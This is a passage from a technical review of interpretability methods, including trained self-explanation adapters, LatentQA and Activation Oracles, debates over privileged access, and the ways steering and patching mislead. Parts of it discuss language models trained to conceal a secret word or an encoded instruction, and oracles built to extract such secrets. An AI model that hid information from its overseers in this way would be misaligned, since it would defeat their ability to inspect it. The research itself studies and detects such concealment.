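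On SAE features, the best adapter lowers the loss by 3.215, and about 85% of that (2.756) comes from adding b to αh. But the loss depends on the label's exact wording, so b could lower it just by making the model write in the style of the labels. The 85% therefore doesn't measure how much b improves the model's understanding of a feature.

### Why the full matrix fails on SAE features

The full matrix is the best map for topic vectors, but it overfits on SAE features. Its loss is 0.64 on the features it was trained on and 1.743 on others, which corresponds to typical label-token probabilities of 53% and 17%, respectively. The adapter with 4,097 parameters does about as well on features outside the training set.

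Pepper and colleagues think the cause is the number of dimensions that the vectors occupy. The tens of thousands of SAE features point in nearly all of the 4,096 available dimensions, which gives the matrix enough freedom to work almost like a lookup table, sending each training feature to a place that produces its label. Topic vectors have over 90% of their variance in about 200 dimensions, so the matrix acts on only a small part of the space. With fewer than a million useful parameters instead of 16.8 million, it has to learn something that many topics share.

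Topics also have many labels each, while SAE features have only one. Pepper and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation for the overfitting with two controls. With one label per topic, the full matrix kept improving on new topics throughout training. With six labels per SAE feature, it still overfitted, and its loss on new features started to rise about a third of the way through the first pass over the data. Dimensionality remains the leading explanation, but the controls don't test it directly.

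The simple map also transfers better to a different kind of vector. In the paper's February 2026 preprint, the αh + b adapter, trained on topics but no SAE features, had a generation score of 41.1% on Neuronpedia's SAE features. The full matrix trained on the same topics scored 23.4%, below the 31.3% for no training.

### How an adapter can beat its own training labels

On SAE features from Llama Scope, a public set for Llama 3.1 8B, the model's descriptions had a lower generation score than labels from example search before training and a higher one after it. With six attempts per feature, the best adapter scored 47.6%, compared with 41.1% for search labels plus paraphrases, 36.6% for search labels alone and 30.1% without training. On detection, the best adapter and the search labels tied at 0.722.

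An adapter can produce better descriptions than the labels it learned from. Pepper and colleagues compare this to regression, where a line fitted through noisy measurements can be closer to the truth than the measurements themselves. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training labels are good and 100 are useless. The adapter would need to treat those 100 features differently to reproduce their labels, but it applies the same α and b to every feature. Training can only find values that work well for most features, and with those values the model may describe the other 100 correctly too. The description's content comes mainly from how the frozen model interprets the vector.

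This works only if the errors in the labels differ from feature to feature, because the adapter will learn any error that most labels share. A full matrix benefits less because it has enough parameters to memorise individual errors.

How much there is to gain depends on the labels. The preprint, whose scores are slightly higher for all four methods but in the same order, also covers other SAEs. On features from an SAE that the company Goodfire trained for the same model, the best adapter scored 62.8% and the paraphrased labels 62.2%. On Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 38.9% and 39.1%. Both results are ties, so at this size the adapter's clear win is limited to Llama Scope. (On a 70B model, the adapter did beat Goodfire's labels.)

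The adapter may also benefit more from having six attempts. Paraphrases all mean roughly the same thing, so if the original label is wrong, the other five probably are too. The adapter's descriptions come from six different strengths and can differ in meaning, so the selection step has more to choose from. Six search labels, each written from a different sample of passages, would be a harder baseline.

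### The event-handler feature

Feature 41101 in Goodfire's SAE, an event-handler feature, shows what training can do for a single feature. The untrained model described it as a mound of earth, an alarm or a formal meeting, depending on the insertion strength, with a generation score of at most 17%.

With an adapter, the descriptions at the same three strengths were:

- "Event listener and callback function definitions in code" (100%)
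- "The code that defines a new event handler or callback function" (98%)
- code that defines an event-handling function, typically in a graphical or event-driven application (100%)

The feature was not in the adapter's training set. All three descriptions agree, so a reader no longer has to guess which one to believe. Across many features, more strengths give an accurate description with the adapter than without it, although trying several strengths still helps.

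Such large improvements are uncommon. Pepper and colleagues counted the features for which no version of the search label ever produced activating text, but at least one self-explanation produced it ten times out of ten. They found 30 among 4,541 Goodfire features and 87 among 3,243 Llama Scope features.

### Does the offset write the label?

Because b is the same for every feature and accounts for most of the improvement in the loss, it could be producing a plausible label whatever the vector is. Pepper and colleagues tested this by inserting a vector of zeros, which leaves only the offset, since f(0) = b.

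The model still wrote fluent labels. With the adapter trained on Llama Scope, it wrote "references to specific locations and their characteristics". With the Goodfire adapter, it described the assistant providing a list of options. With the adapter trained on Wikipedia topics, it named the Russian composer of the opera *Eugene Onegin*. None of these labels describes anything in the vector, even though the last is as specific as any correct answer.

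Pepper and colleagues reply that b encodes a prior, or default, for what a label looks like, and that the vector determines which label the model writes. They support this with an adapter trained on Goodfire labels in capital letters. If they are right, the capitals should disappear as the vector gets stronger. The table gives averages for 1,000 features and the description of feature 41101 at each strength.

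| Strength | Labels in capitals | Generation score | Description of feature 41101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% | The assistant is explaining a new concept or feature |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% | The assistant is explaining how to handle input |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% | Event handling and callbacks in programming |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% | Event handling and callbacks in programming |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% | A function that runs when something happens |
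| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% | The preposition "on" or "at" |

At strength 0.5, the description is close to what the Goodfire adapter produces from a vector of zeros. The right answer appears at intermediate strengths, where the offset and the vector both influence the description. At 5.5, the vector dominates and the description goes wrong in the same way as self-explanations produced without training.

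The scores also show that the prior can't explain the average result. Labels at strength 0.5 come mostly from the offset and score 12.6%, so the offset alone would probably score no higher, well below the 42.8% at strength 2.1. The topic vectors are stronger evidence. With the full matrix, the model's description matched the right topic out of about 50,000 for 93.7% of new vectors, compared with 1.3% without training. An offset that produced the same answer every time could not match that many vectors to their topics.

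None of this guarantees that a particular label came from the feature. If a Goodfire adapter describes a feature as "the assistant is providing a list", the description might be correct, or it might only reflect the adapter's prior. Comparing it with the output for a zero vector takes little compute, but a generation score is a better check. Detection scores are less useful here because they can favour the generic labels that the prior produces. For one feature of the 70B model, a label about technical explanations of software had a detection score of 0.80 and a generation score of zero. At a higher strength, the adapter produced a label about embedded and operating systems, which scored zero on detection and 100% on generation. Pepper and colleagues chose this feature because its detection and generation scores differ so much, but in the 20 most extreme cases for each of two adapters, the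 label with the best generation score came from the higher strength 17 times.

### Hidden answers in two-step questions

An adapter can also describe ordinary activations, which contain many features at once. Pepper and colleagues tested this with prompts like "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". Llama 3.1 8B answers "Athens" immediately. It may have worked out "Plato" on the way, but that name is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers took 500 such prompts for which the model could answer both the full question and the first step. They inserted activations from 20 token positions in all 32 layers and checked whether any of the resulting descriptions included the intermediate answer.

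The αh + b adapter trained on Wikipedia topics found the intermediate answer for 73.0% of prompts at its best layer, compared with 67.0% for probes. Pooling all layers raised these figures to 91.0% for the adapter and 85.6% for probes. Untrained self-explanation reached 56.4% with the layers pooled.

The methods need different training data. The adapter learned from topic vectors and their descriptions, with no two-step questions. It lets the language model answer in free text, so its answers aren't limited to a set of training labels as those of a classification probe are. Its results still depend on the training data. An adapter trained on Llama Scope features found only 66.4% of the intermediate answers and often described the current token instead, probably because many SAE features represent individual tokens.

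The 91.0% success rate overstates what someone could learn without already knowing the answer. The adapter generated 10 descriptions for each position and layer, or 6,400 per prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one contained the correct name. Among prompts where the trained and untrained methods both succeeded, only 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions contained the correct name (0.38% without training). Someone who didn't know to look for Plato would have to pick his name out of thousands of descriptions. The result is good evidence that the information is in the activations, but it doesn't show that the adapter can reliably report it.

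### Training a copy of the model to answer questions

The second remedy changes the explainer, the model that writes the explanation. For LatentQA, first released in 2024, Pan and colleagues copy the subject model and fine-tune the copy, training it further on new examples so that it can answer questions about inserted activations.

Each training example starts with a prompt such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The subject model processes the prompt. The explainer then receives activations from the subject model's layer 15 at its own layer 0, along with a question such as "How will the assistant speak?" Training raises the probability of the answer "Like a pirate". OpenAI's o1-preview helped write the 16,732 examples, which cover goals, personas and facts given in the prompt.

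If the explainer always received the activations for "Imagine you are a pirate", it could learn to copy the word "pirate" from them. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes give it only the activations for "What color is the sky?" These still contain information about the pirate, because attention carries it forward from the earlier tokens.

The trained explainer answered questions about a subject's attributes, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Its accuracy averaged 70% over six tasks, against 32% for Patchscopes on the same model, Llama 3 8B. The reported 32-point advantage over linear probes mixes the effect of the method with the effect of a newer model, because the probe figures come from the Patchscopes paper, which used GPT-J. In another test, a hidden instruction told the model to imitate one of 25 scientists, and the explainer identified the scientist 92% of the time.

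*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports that LatentQA's released code and checkpoint did not reproduce the system. But the general approach doesn't depend on that code. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained their own explainers partly on LatentQA's data and got useful results.

### Activation Oracles

Barez and colleagues list generalisation as an open problem for LatentQA. Karvonen and colleagues tried to improve generalisation with a larger and more varied training set, and they call the resulting explainers Activation Oracles.

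| Training task | Examples | What the explainer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (the LatentQA data) | 64,000 | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no to questions such as "Is this statement true?" |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens that came before or after the activations |

Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples. When Karvonen and colleagues held the total at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included context prediction did better on most tests than one without it. Training Qwen3-8B on all one million examples took about 10 hours on one GPU.

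They insert a vector v by adding it after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as the vector h already at that position, so its strength doesn't need to be tuned for each input. When h was replaced instead, as in LatentQA, the activations at the placeholders grew by a factor of 100,000 at this layer during training.

The hardest tests involve models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one, the subject model hints at a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%. The oracle's training included no activations from models with secrets like these. But methods that only prompt the subject model did better than the oracle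 on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

Oracles did less well with facts that a model had learned about fictional people. Given the activations for a person's name, oracles for the open models named attributes such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training. The subject models answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the activations don't represent these facts robustly, because the subject models' accuracy fell to about 55% when the same questions required a yes-or-no answer.

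Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding SAE features to the training set. They used about 45,000 features whose GPT-5 mini labels had detection scores above 80%, and trained the oracle to answer yes-or-no questions about each one. In a separate task, the oracle wrote the passages that activate a feature most. It became much better at describing its own features, but its descriptions did not surpass GPT-5 mini's labels. Pepper and colleagues' adapters did beat the search labels for Llama Scope, but those labels had a generation score of only 37%, so label quality may explain much of the difference.

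Fine-tuning also lets the explainer learn to guess, because it adjusts millions of parameters, whereas an adapter with only α and b can't learn a separate response for each kind of input. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often answer incorrectly and rarely express doubt. Bauer and colleagues blame some of this on the LatentQA data, where the questions are about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, so training rewards guessing. They wrote new questions about the subject model's reasoning, in which the oracle receives activations from the first part of a reasoning text and is asked about the second. With this and other changes, the share of answers free of invented details rose from 69% to 85% on their benchmark. Even so, training the oracle for specific classification tasks never beat simple linear probes.

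They also recommend asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, a single answer from the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers per case and kept only the 19.4% of cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%. The same check might catch labels that come from an adapter's offset. When Pepper and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the Wikipedia adapter with a vector of zeros, the answers included Turgenev, Soviet filmmakers and émigré authors. These would fail a test for agreement on a name, but might pass one for agreement on Russian culture.

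## Whether an explanation reflects the feature or the knowledge of the model describing it

A correct answer about an activation can include facts that the explainer added, a problem that already arose with Patchscopes. If an explainer receives the activations for a phrase about New Zealand and answers that the currency is the New Zealand dollar, the subject model may have worked out "dollar" itself, or the activations may hold only "New Zealand". In the second case, the explainer supplied the currency from its own knowledge, and the answer doesn't show what the subject model computed.

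Two studies seem to disagree about how often an explanation reflects the describing model's knowledge rather than the feature. Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that explainers often describe the input text or their own knowledge. Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model has an advantage in describing its own internals.

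Millicent Li's team and Belinda Li's team both discuss "privileged access", but they test different claims. For Millicent Li's team, information is privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. For Belinda Li's team, privileged access means that a model trained to explain its own computations should do so more accurately than another model trained to explain those same computations. Both teams could be right, since an explainer might beat every other model only because it is the best at recovering the text that the subject model read.

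### A baseline without activations

Millicent Li and colleagues reran the six tasks on which Pan and colleagues compared LatentQA with Patchscopes. Each item consists of a text snippet that mentions, for example, a country, an athlete or a product, and a question about a related fact, such as the athlete's sport. The same model served as subject and explainer. For the baseline, they gave that model the snippet and the question as ordinary text, with no activations.

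| Average accuracy on six tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer trained on the LatentQA data | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained explainer does no better than the baseline. It still depends on the activations to find out which country or athlete the question is about, because it never sees the snippet. But an explainer can do well on these tasks just by recovering the name and already knowing the fact. A high score therefore can't show that the subject model contributed anything beyond its input.

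The Patchscopes figure is less certain than the others. When the team ran the Llama experiments one after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. They attributed the rise to non-determinism, though it would be surprisingly large for that cause. Both figures are well below the baseline.

Some answers show where the explainer's words come from. For a snippet about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, the trained explainer gave the official currency as "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", apparently repeating the snippet. When the question used the term "monetary unit" instead, it gave the New Zealand dollar. When the question stated that the currency must be the shekel, its answer agreed.

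### Recovering the text from the activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts produce different activations in transformer language models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that, under the proof's conditions, only one text matches the activations, and the difficulty is finding it efficiently. So an explainer could in principle work out from the full set of activations anything it could work out from the text.

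The proof doesn't show that explainers learn to do this. To test how easily a language model can do it, Millicent Li's team trained models to reconstruct passages from layer 15 activations, using 8.8 million passages, and tested them on the snippets from the six tasks. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. With the activations of every token, the reconstructions of Llama's input scored 95. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13. In one case, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which has the right topic and year but the wrong stadium.

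They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model and asked the original questions. With text recovered from all the activations, accuracy averaged 0.64, the same as for the trained explainer. With text recovered from one activation, accuracy averaged about 0.3. This one-activation method did significantly better than Patchscopes on two tasks and significantly worse on three, although Patchscopes had 32 chances at each question, one for each layer where the vector could go. Limited to a single layer, Patchscopes averaged about 0.1.

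The paper's tables contain exceptions to its claim that reconstruction always outperforms the trained explainer when both use a single layer. At layer 15, the trained explainer scores higher on athletes' positions (0.68 against 0.58) and sports (0.83 against 0.76). Recovered text can account for most of what these explainers get right, but perhaps not all.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives a similar estimate from a different setup. An explainer trained only to reconstruct the source text scored 0.411 overall, while one built from the subject model and trained to answer questions scored 0.516. Recovering the text was therefore enough to reach about 80% of the higher score.

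*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the apparent successes of Activation Oracles to the same shortcut, which it calls text inversion. Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting the tokens near an activation, so it mainly learns to paraphrase the nearby text.

### When the subject and the explainer know different things

To separate the two models' knowledge, Millicent Li's team taught the subject model facts that the explainer had never seen. They made up 72 people, each with a country, a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and trained the subject model on 500 biographies and interviews per person. There were three versions of the facts:

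- **Plausible.** Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- **Shuffled.** Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- **Invented.** Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

The subject model then processed "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the explainer answered questions about him from the activations. The table gives the accuracy on questions about country of origin. Both models were based on Llama 3.1 8B.

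| Facts the subject learned | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained explainer seems to read the subject model's knowledge well when the facts are plausible, but it fails when the facts don't fit the names. With invented facts, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the subject model could recall 50 to 92% of the facts, depending on the attribute.

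For the subject model that had learned shuffled facts, the team also marked the same answers against the plausible countries, which this model had not learned. The trained explainer scored 0.94. It had evidently recovered the name and then given the country that people with such names usually come from. It scored lower, 0.72, with a subject that had learned the plausible countries, so the subject's knowledge of the right answer didn't help.

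These results would be more damaging if the activations clearly contained the facts, but a model that has processed only "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't yet need to retrieve his favourite sport. To check whether the facts were present, the team used a larger set of 200 invented people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained probes on 160 people and tested them on the other 40. The probes were right 18 to 38% of the time, and an explainer trained on the same fictional world, but not on those 40 people, was right 15 to 33% of the time. So the explainer may have missed little that a probe could find. But 160 examples are very few for training a probe on vectors with 4,096 entries, and the activations may contain the facts in a form the probes couldn't learn.

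The result is clearer when the roles are reversed, so that the explainer has learned about the invented people and the subject model has not. A faithful explainer should then score zero, because the activations can't contain facts that the subject never learned. The trained explainer still gave the right answer 12 to 45% of the time, from memory or by guessing, not from the subject model. Many of these answers were probably guesses from the short list of options, since before its LatentQA training the explainer could recall most of the attributes far more often than that.

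### Signs of more than recovered text

Karvonen and colleagues based their test with fictional people on the version with shuffled facts, whose data were not public. Accuracy was only 14% on open models but 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger commercial model from Anthropic. They argue that the highest achievable accuracy is unclear, partly because probes had done so poorly in the original study. Some of the improvement over untrained models could come from better guessing, since training may teach an oracle which foods and sports are likely answers. Running the same oracle on a subject model that had never learned about these people would show how much comes from guessing.

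Their oracles had some success on the secret-word test, which is harder to attribute to text recovery or general knowledge, because the word appears nowhere in the text and different subject models have different words.

An explainer can also beat a baseline that reads the text. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. With the activations of the last 50 tokens, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 for correctness, higher than Qwen3-8B scored when it answered the same question from the full text. With only the final activation, the oracle scored 1.26. Even 2.10 is a poor score, and the team warns that language-model judges are noisy on open-ended answers. But the result suggests that some of what an oracle reports isn't easy to get from the text.

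Millicent Li's team also found a small effect of this kind. They gave a subject model a person's shuffled attributes, ending with "Their name is", and inserted the resulting activations into an explainer model that had learned only the plausible facts. At the last layers, the explainer produced part of the correct name 14% of the time, but never a full name. The subject model was about to write the first name, so its activations already contained it, and the explainer could output it without having learned the facts behind it.

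### Training a model on its own features

Belinda Li and colleagues worked with SAE features as well as ordinary activations. They inserted each Llama 3.1 8B feature at an explainer's embedding layer and trained the explainer to write the feature's Neuronpedia label. Unlike training an adapter, this changes the explainer's own weights. The team trained several models on the same features and tested them on 1,550 others. GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each description matched the existing label, here from 0 to 100.

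| Explainer for Llama 3.1 8B's features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, five strengths tried | 40.1 |

The explainers beat the nearest-neighbour baseline in the fourth row, so they learned more than a lookup table. Training also matters much more than the choice of model. It adds 36 points to Llama 3.1 8B's score, while using Llama instead of Qwen adds only about six.

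The advantage is larger with less data. With 1,024 training features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, Llama reached 71 to 89% of its final score, depending on the measure and the type of vector. Qwen reached 24 to 66%, and nearest neighbour 55 to 75%. Belinda Li's team estimates that self-explanation needs about a hundredth as much data as nearest neighbour for comparable results.

The largest gap appears on whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training. These have no labels, so the score is the correlation between the real activations and those that a simulator predicts from the description. The correlation was 0.497 for Llama and 0.211 for Qwen. But whole activations are also where an explainer can recover the input text. An explainer that could only identify the current token and its surroundings might still score well, because similar text tends to produce similar activations.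 The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of Llama's lead comes from recovering the text better and how much from describing anything the subject model added to it.

The scores on SAE features have a different weakness. The explainer is trained on labels from example search, and the judge scores it by its agreement with other labels from the same method. A score of 76.2 therefore means that the explainer is good at predicting these labels, including the wrong ones.

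Still, the explainer doesn't simply reproduce errors in the labels it learned from. One feature is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but its Neuronpedia label is about technical and computational terms. The trained explainer described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. The team reviewed 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, and blamed the label for about 44 and found only about 28 clear mistakes by the explainer. Simulation scores a description by how well it predicts the feature's real activations on text, not by how well it matches the label. On this measure, the explainer scored higher than the labels it had learned from, as Pepper and colleagues' adapters sometimes did. But simulation doesn't test whether the explainer can identify the feature's effect on the output.

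### Whether it has to be the same model

Llama 3 8B explains Llama 3.1 8B as well as Llama 3.1 8B explains itself. The two have the same architecture and similar training, and their activations on the same text have an average similarity of about 97%. The similarity is 85% for the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, which gives slightly worse descriptions, and close to zero for Qwen. Belinda Li's team concludes that a model gives better explanations when its activations resemble those of the model it is explaining.

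Llama 3.1 70B is more capable than the 8B model but was worse at explaining the 8B model's features and activations. The 70B model's vectors have more dimensions, so a linear map has to convert the 8B model's vectors before they are inserted. This map normally starts out random and is trained along with the explainer. Training it beforehand to turn the 8B model's activations into the 70B model's activations on the same text raised scores by 14% on SAE features and to 2.7 times their previous level on whole activations. Part of the 70B model's original disadvantage therefore came from poor conversion between the two models' vectors.

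Millicent Li's team trained Ministral to explain Llama's activations. It scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six tasks, while Llama scored 0.41 to 0.84 on its own activations. Ministral averaged 0.68 when given the text, so it had the knowledge to answer but couldn't decode the activations, possibly because it needed more training. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), a shared explainer with a small trained adapter for each subject model did about as well as strong self-explanation baselines, so a model can learn to decode another model's activations if the adapter is good enough.

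Similarity to the subject model isn't the only factor that matters. Gemma 2 9B scored 43.5 when describing its own features, while its instruction-following version scored 57.1 on the same features. The instruction-following version is presumably less similar to the subject but better at writing descriptions. In the forum post *When activation oracles learn not to read*, starting from the subject model was even a handicap. An oracle trained on top of a model that hides a secret word rarely recovered that word, perhaps because it inherited the tendency not to say it.

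Together these results favour a modest reading of privileged access. A copy of the subject model can already interpret the subject's vectors, so it doesn't have to learn a translation. This helps, especially when labels are scarce, but a closely related model has the same advantage, and the advantage doesn't require a model to inspect its own workings. Barez and colleagues make a related point in their survey, citing evidence that models predict their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than they predict that of other models.

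### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Belinda Li's team also trained explainers to predict the result of activation patching, the kind of test that Huang and colleagues used on neurons. For example, they pasted activations from "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of". The explainer receives the Paris prompt, the inserted vector and its location, and predicts whether the answer changes and to what. This task comes closer than any of the labelling tasks to testing what a feature does.

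| Predictions exactly right | Subject: Qwen3-8B | Subject: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, with the vector | 64.0% | 48.6% |
| Same model, without the vector | 59.9% | 45.2% |
| The other model, with the vector | 54.1% | 41.7% |
| Same model, untrained | 5.0% | 3.2% |

Each model predicts its own behaviour best, even without the vector. The second row shows that leaving the vector out lowers the explainer's score by only three to four points, and that it still predicts better than the other model does with the vector. Most of the advantage probably comes from the prompt. The explainer processes it in nearly the same way as the subject model does, so it can predict the subject's answer fairly well from the prompt alone.

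In a third task, which involves no vector, the subject model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, and the explainer predicts how the answer would change without the hint. Qwen's predictions about itself were correct 83.4% of the time, while Llama's predictions about Qwen were correct 58.1% of the time. A model explaining itself can do well by working out how it would answer without the hint, so high accuracy on this task doesn't necessarily mean that it describes its features well.

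In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of privileged access must not be solvable from cues in the input. They re-examined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B learned from examples to predict labels computed from its own activations. A simple classifier given only the input's raw word vectors did as well or better. When the researchers derived the labels from an arbitrary direction in activation space, unrelated to the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

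### What this means for a single feature

An SAE feature's decoder vector doesn't come from any particular passage, so a model explaining it has no input text to recover. This removes the most serious objection in Millicent Li's study. But because the study's experiments all use activations from real inputs, they provide little direct evidence about how often explanations of isolated features are wrong.

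Her team's other objection still applies in a weaker form. An explainer may identify a word or topic from the vector and fill in the rest from what it learned in training, as Gemma seems to have done with "charity" for the "Char" feature. Using the subject model as its own explainer avoids some of the problem, since both have learned the same facts. But what a model has learned about charity is different from what a feature for "Char" responds to. The risk grows when someone trains an explainer on one model and uses it on a version with further training, because the new version may have learned things that the explainer hasn't.

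For features, the equivalent of the no-activation baseline is a control that uses a zero vector or another feature's vector. Pepper and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues ran such controls, and their results suggest that, on average, the feature's own vector contributes information. Researchers still have to test a description's details one at a time to find out which ones come from the vector. For example, if the description says that a feature is about charitable gifts, text about gifts that avoids words starting with "Char" should activate the feature.

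Belinda Li's results support labeling features in bulk by training a copy of the model on good labels for about a thousand features per layer, then using it to describe the others. But the copy's descriptions can't independently confirm the labels from example search. It was trained to reproduce those labels, so the two may agree because they share a mistake.

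## When steered output gives the wrong explanation

An explainer can describe steered text accurately and still mislabel the feature. The text shows how the model responds to an altered activation, which may differ from what the feature does when the model activates it without intervention. This difference can have several causes, and simple controls catch many but not all of the resulting errors.

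### Activations the model never produces

Steering adds αd to a vector that the model computed from text, and the sum may be unlike any vector the model would compute from text. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural activations with activations altered by three common methods: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and swapping a learned set of directions between two inputs. With each method, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than two samples of natural activations differed from each other. Steering can change activations much more than a reconstruction does, and Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

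They built a small network to show how this can mislead. It reads four numbers and answers "A" if any of its three hidden units becomes active. The natural inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is zero for all four inputs. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit's value becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network now answers "A", as the researcher expected, but only because of a unit that is silent on every natural input.

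An abnormal activation is harmless if it differs from natural ones only in directions that don't affect later layers, because the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues also designed their harmful examples by hand, so these show that the error can happen but not how often it does.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that activates most strongly on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions like "Are you sentient?" included a disclaimer. If a label based on the activating passages also described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should have kept that share high. At strength 500, about a third of the typical length of the residual stream vector, the share fell to 34.4%. The model instead wrote about being deep in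 contemplation and pondering the nature of thought.

Most of the steered answers were repetitive, though someone who read only one fluent answer might conclude that this is a contemplation feature. Only 12 of 96 were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied in vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check for broken text looks for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row, and it flagged none of the repetitive answers.

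In the same study, steering with random vectors reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary to 0.65 of its normal level. Subtracting a feature for philosophy of mind, at a strength that distorted the residual stream by the same amount, reduced it equally. Any large intervention can do this damage, so a loss of variety is not evidence about a feature. The content of the text can still be informative, because it differed between the random vectors and the feature.

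### Pathways that are normally dormant

An intervention can also produce the expected output through a part of the network that does nothing on real inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for subspace patching, which copies an activation's value along one or more directions from one run into another. Their simplest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

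output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries x to the output. The value h₁ varies with x but isn't connected to the output, and h₂ is connected but is always zero. Suppose that x is 1, and a researcher copies the value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ from a run where x is 5. The two runs differ in h₁ but not in h₂, yet the patch adds to both:

(1, 0, 1) → (3, 2, 1), so output = 2·2 + 1 = 5

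The network now behaves exactly as if x were 5, so the direction appears to carry x.

Steering can do this more easily, because the researcher chooses how much to add and doesn't need a difference between two runs. Adding 2 to h₂ gives (1, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, although h₂ is zero on every real input. The same thing may have happened with the SAE features in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* that never became active but had specific effects when steered.

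Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to someone, and it has to predict that person's name. It normally predicts "Mary", and a patch is meant to make it prefer "John". The researchers trained one direction for this in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

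| What the patch copied | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction, minus the part that the relevant later components cannot read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching the direction has a large effect, although patching the whole activation does not shift the output as intended. Removing the unreadable part of the direction eliminates most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch activates a dormant pathway. They consider the residual stream safer because everything earlier layers computed at that position has to pass through it.

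In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and show that good directions also fail the test of removing the unreadable part. In the three-value network, h₃ is the correct direction, but removing its unreadable part leaves only 20% of its effect, so the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component can matter without changing the answer, since several components contribute to the same signal.

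The reply weakens the test but doesn't explain why part of the MLP's activation has more effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. If this approximation holds for the MLP patch, the rest contributes about −55 points (the whole's −8 minus the part's 46.7).

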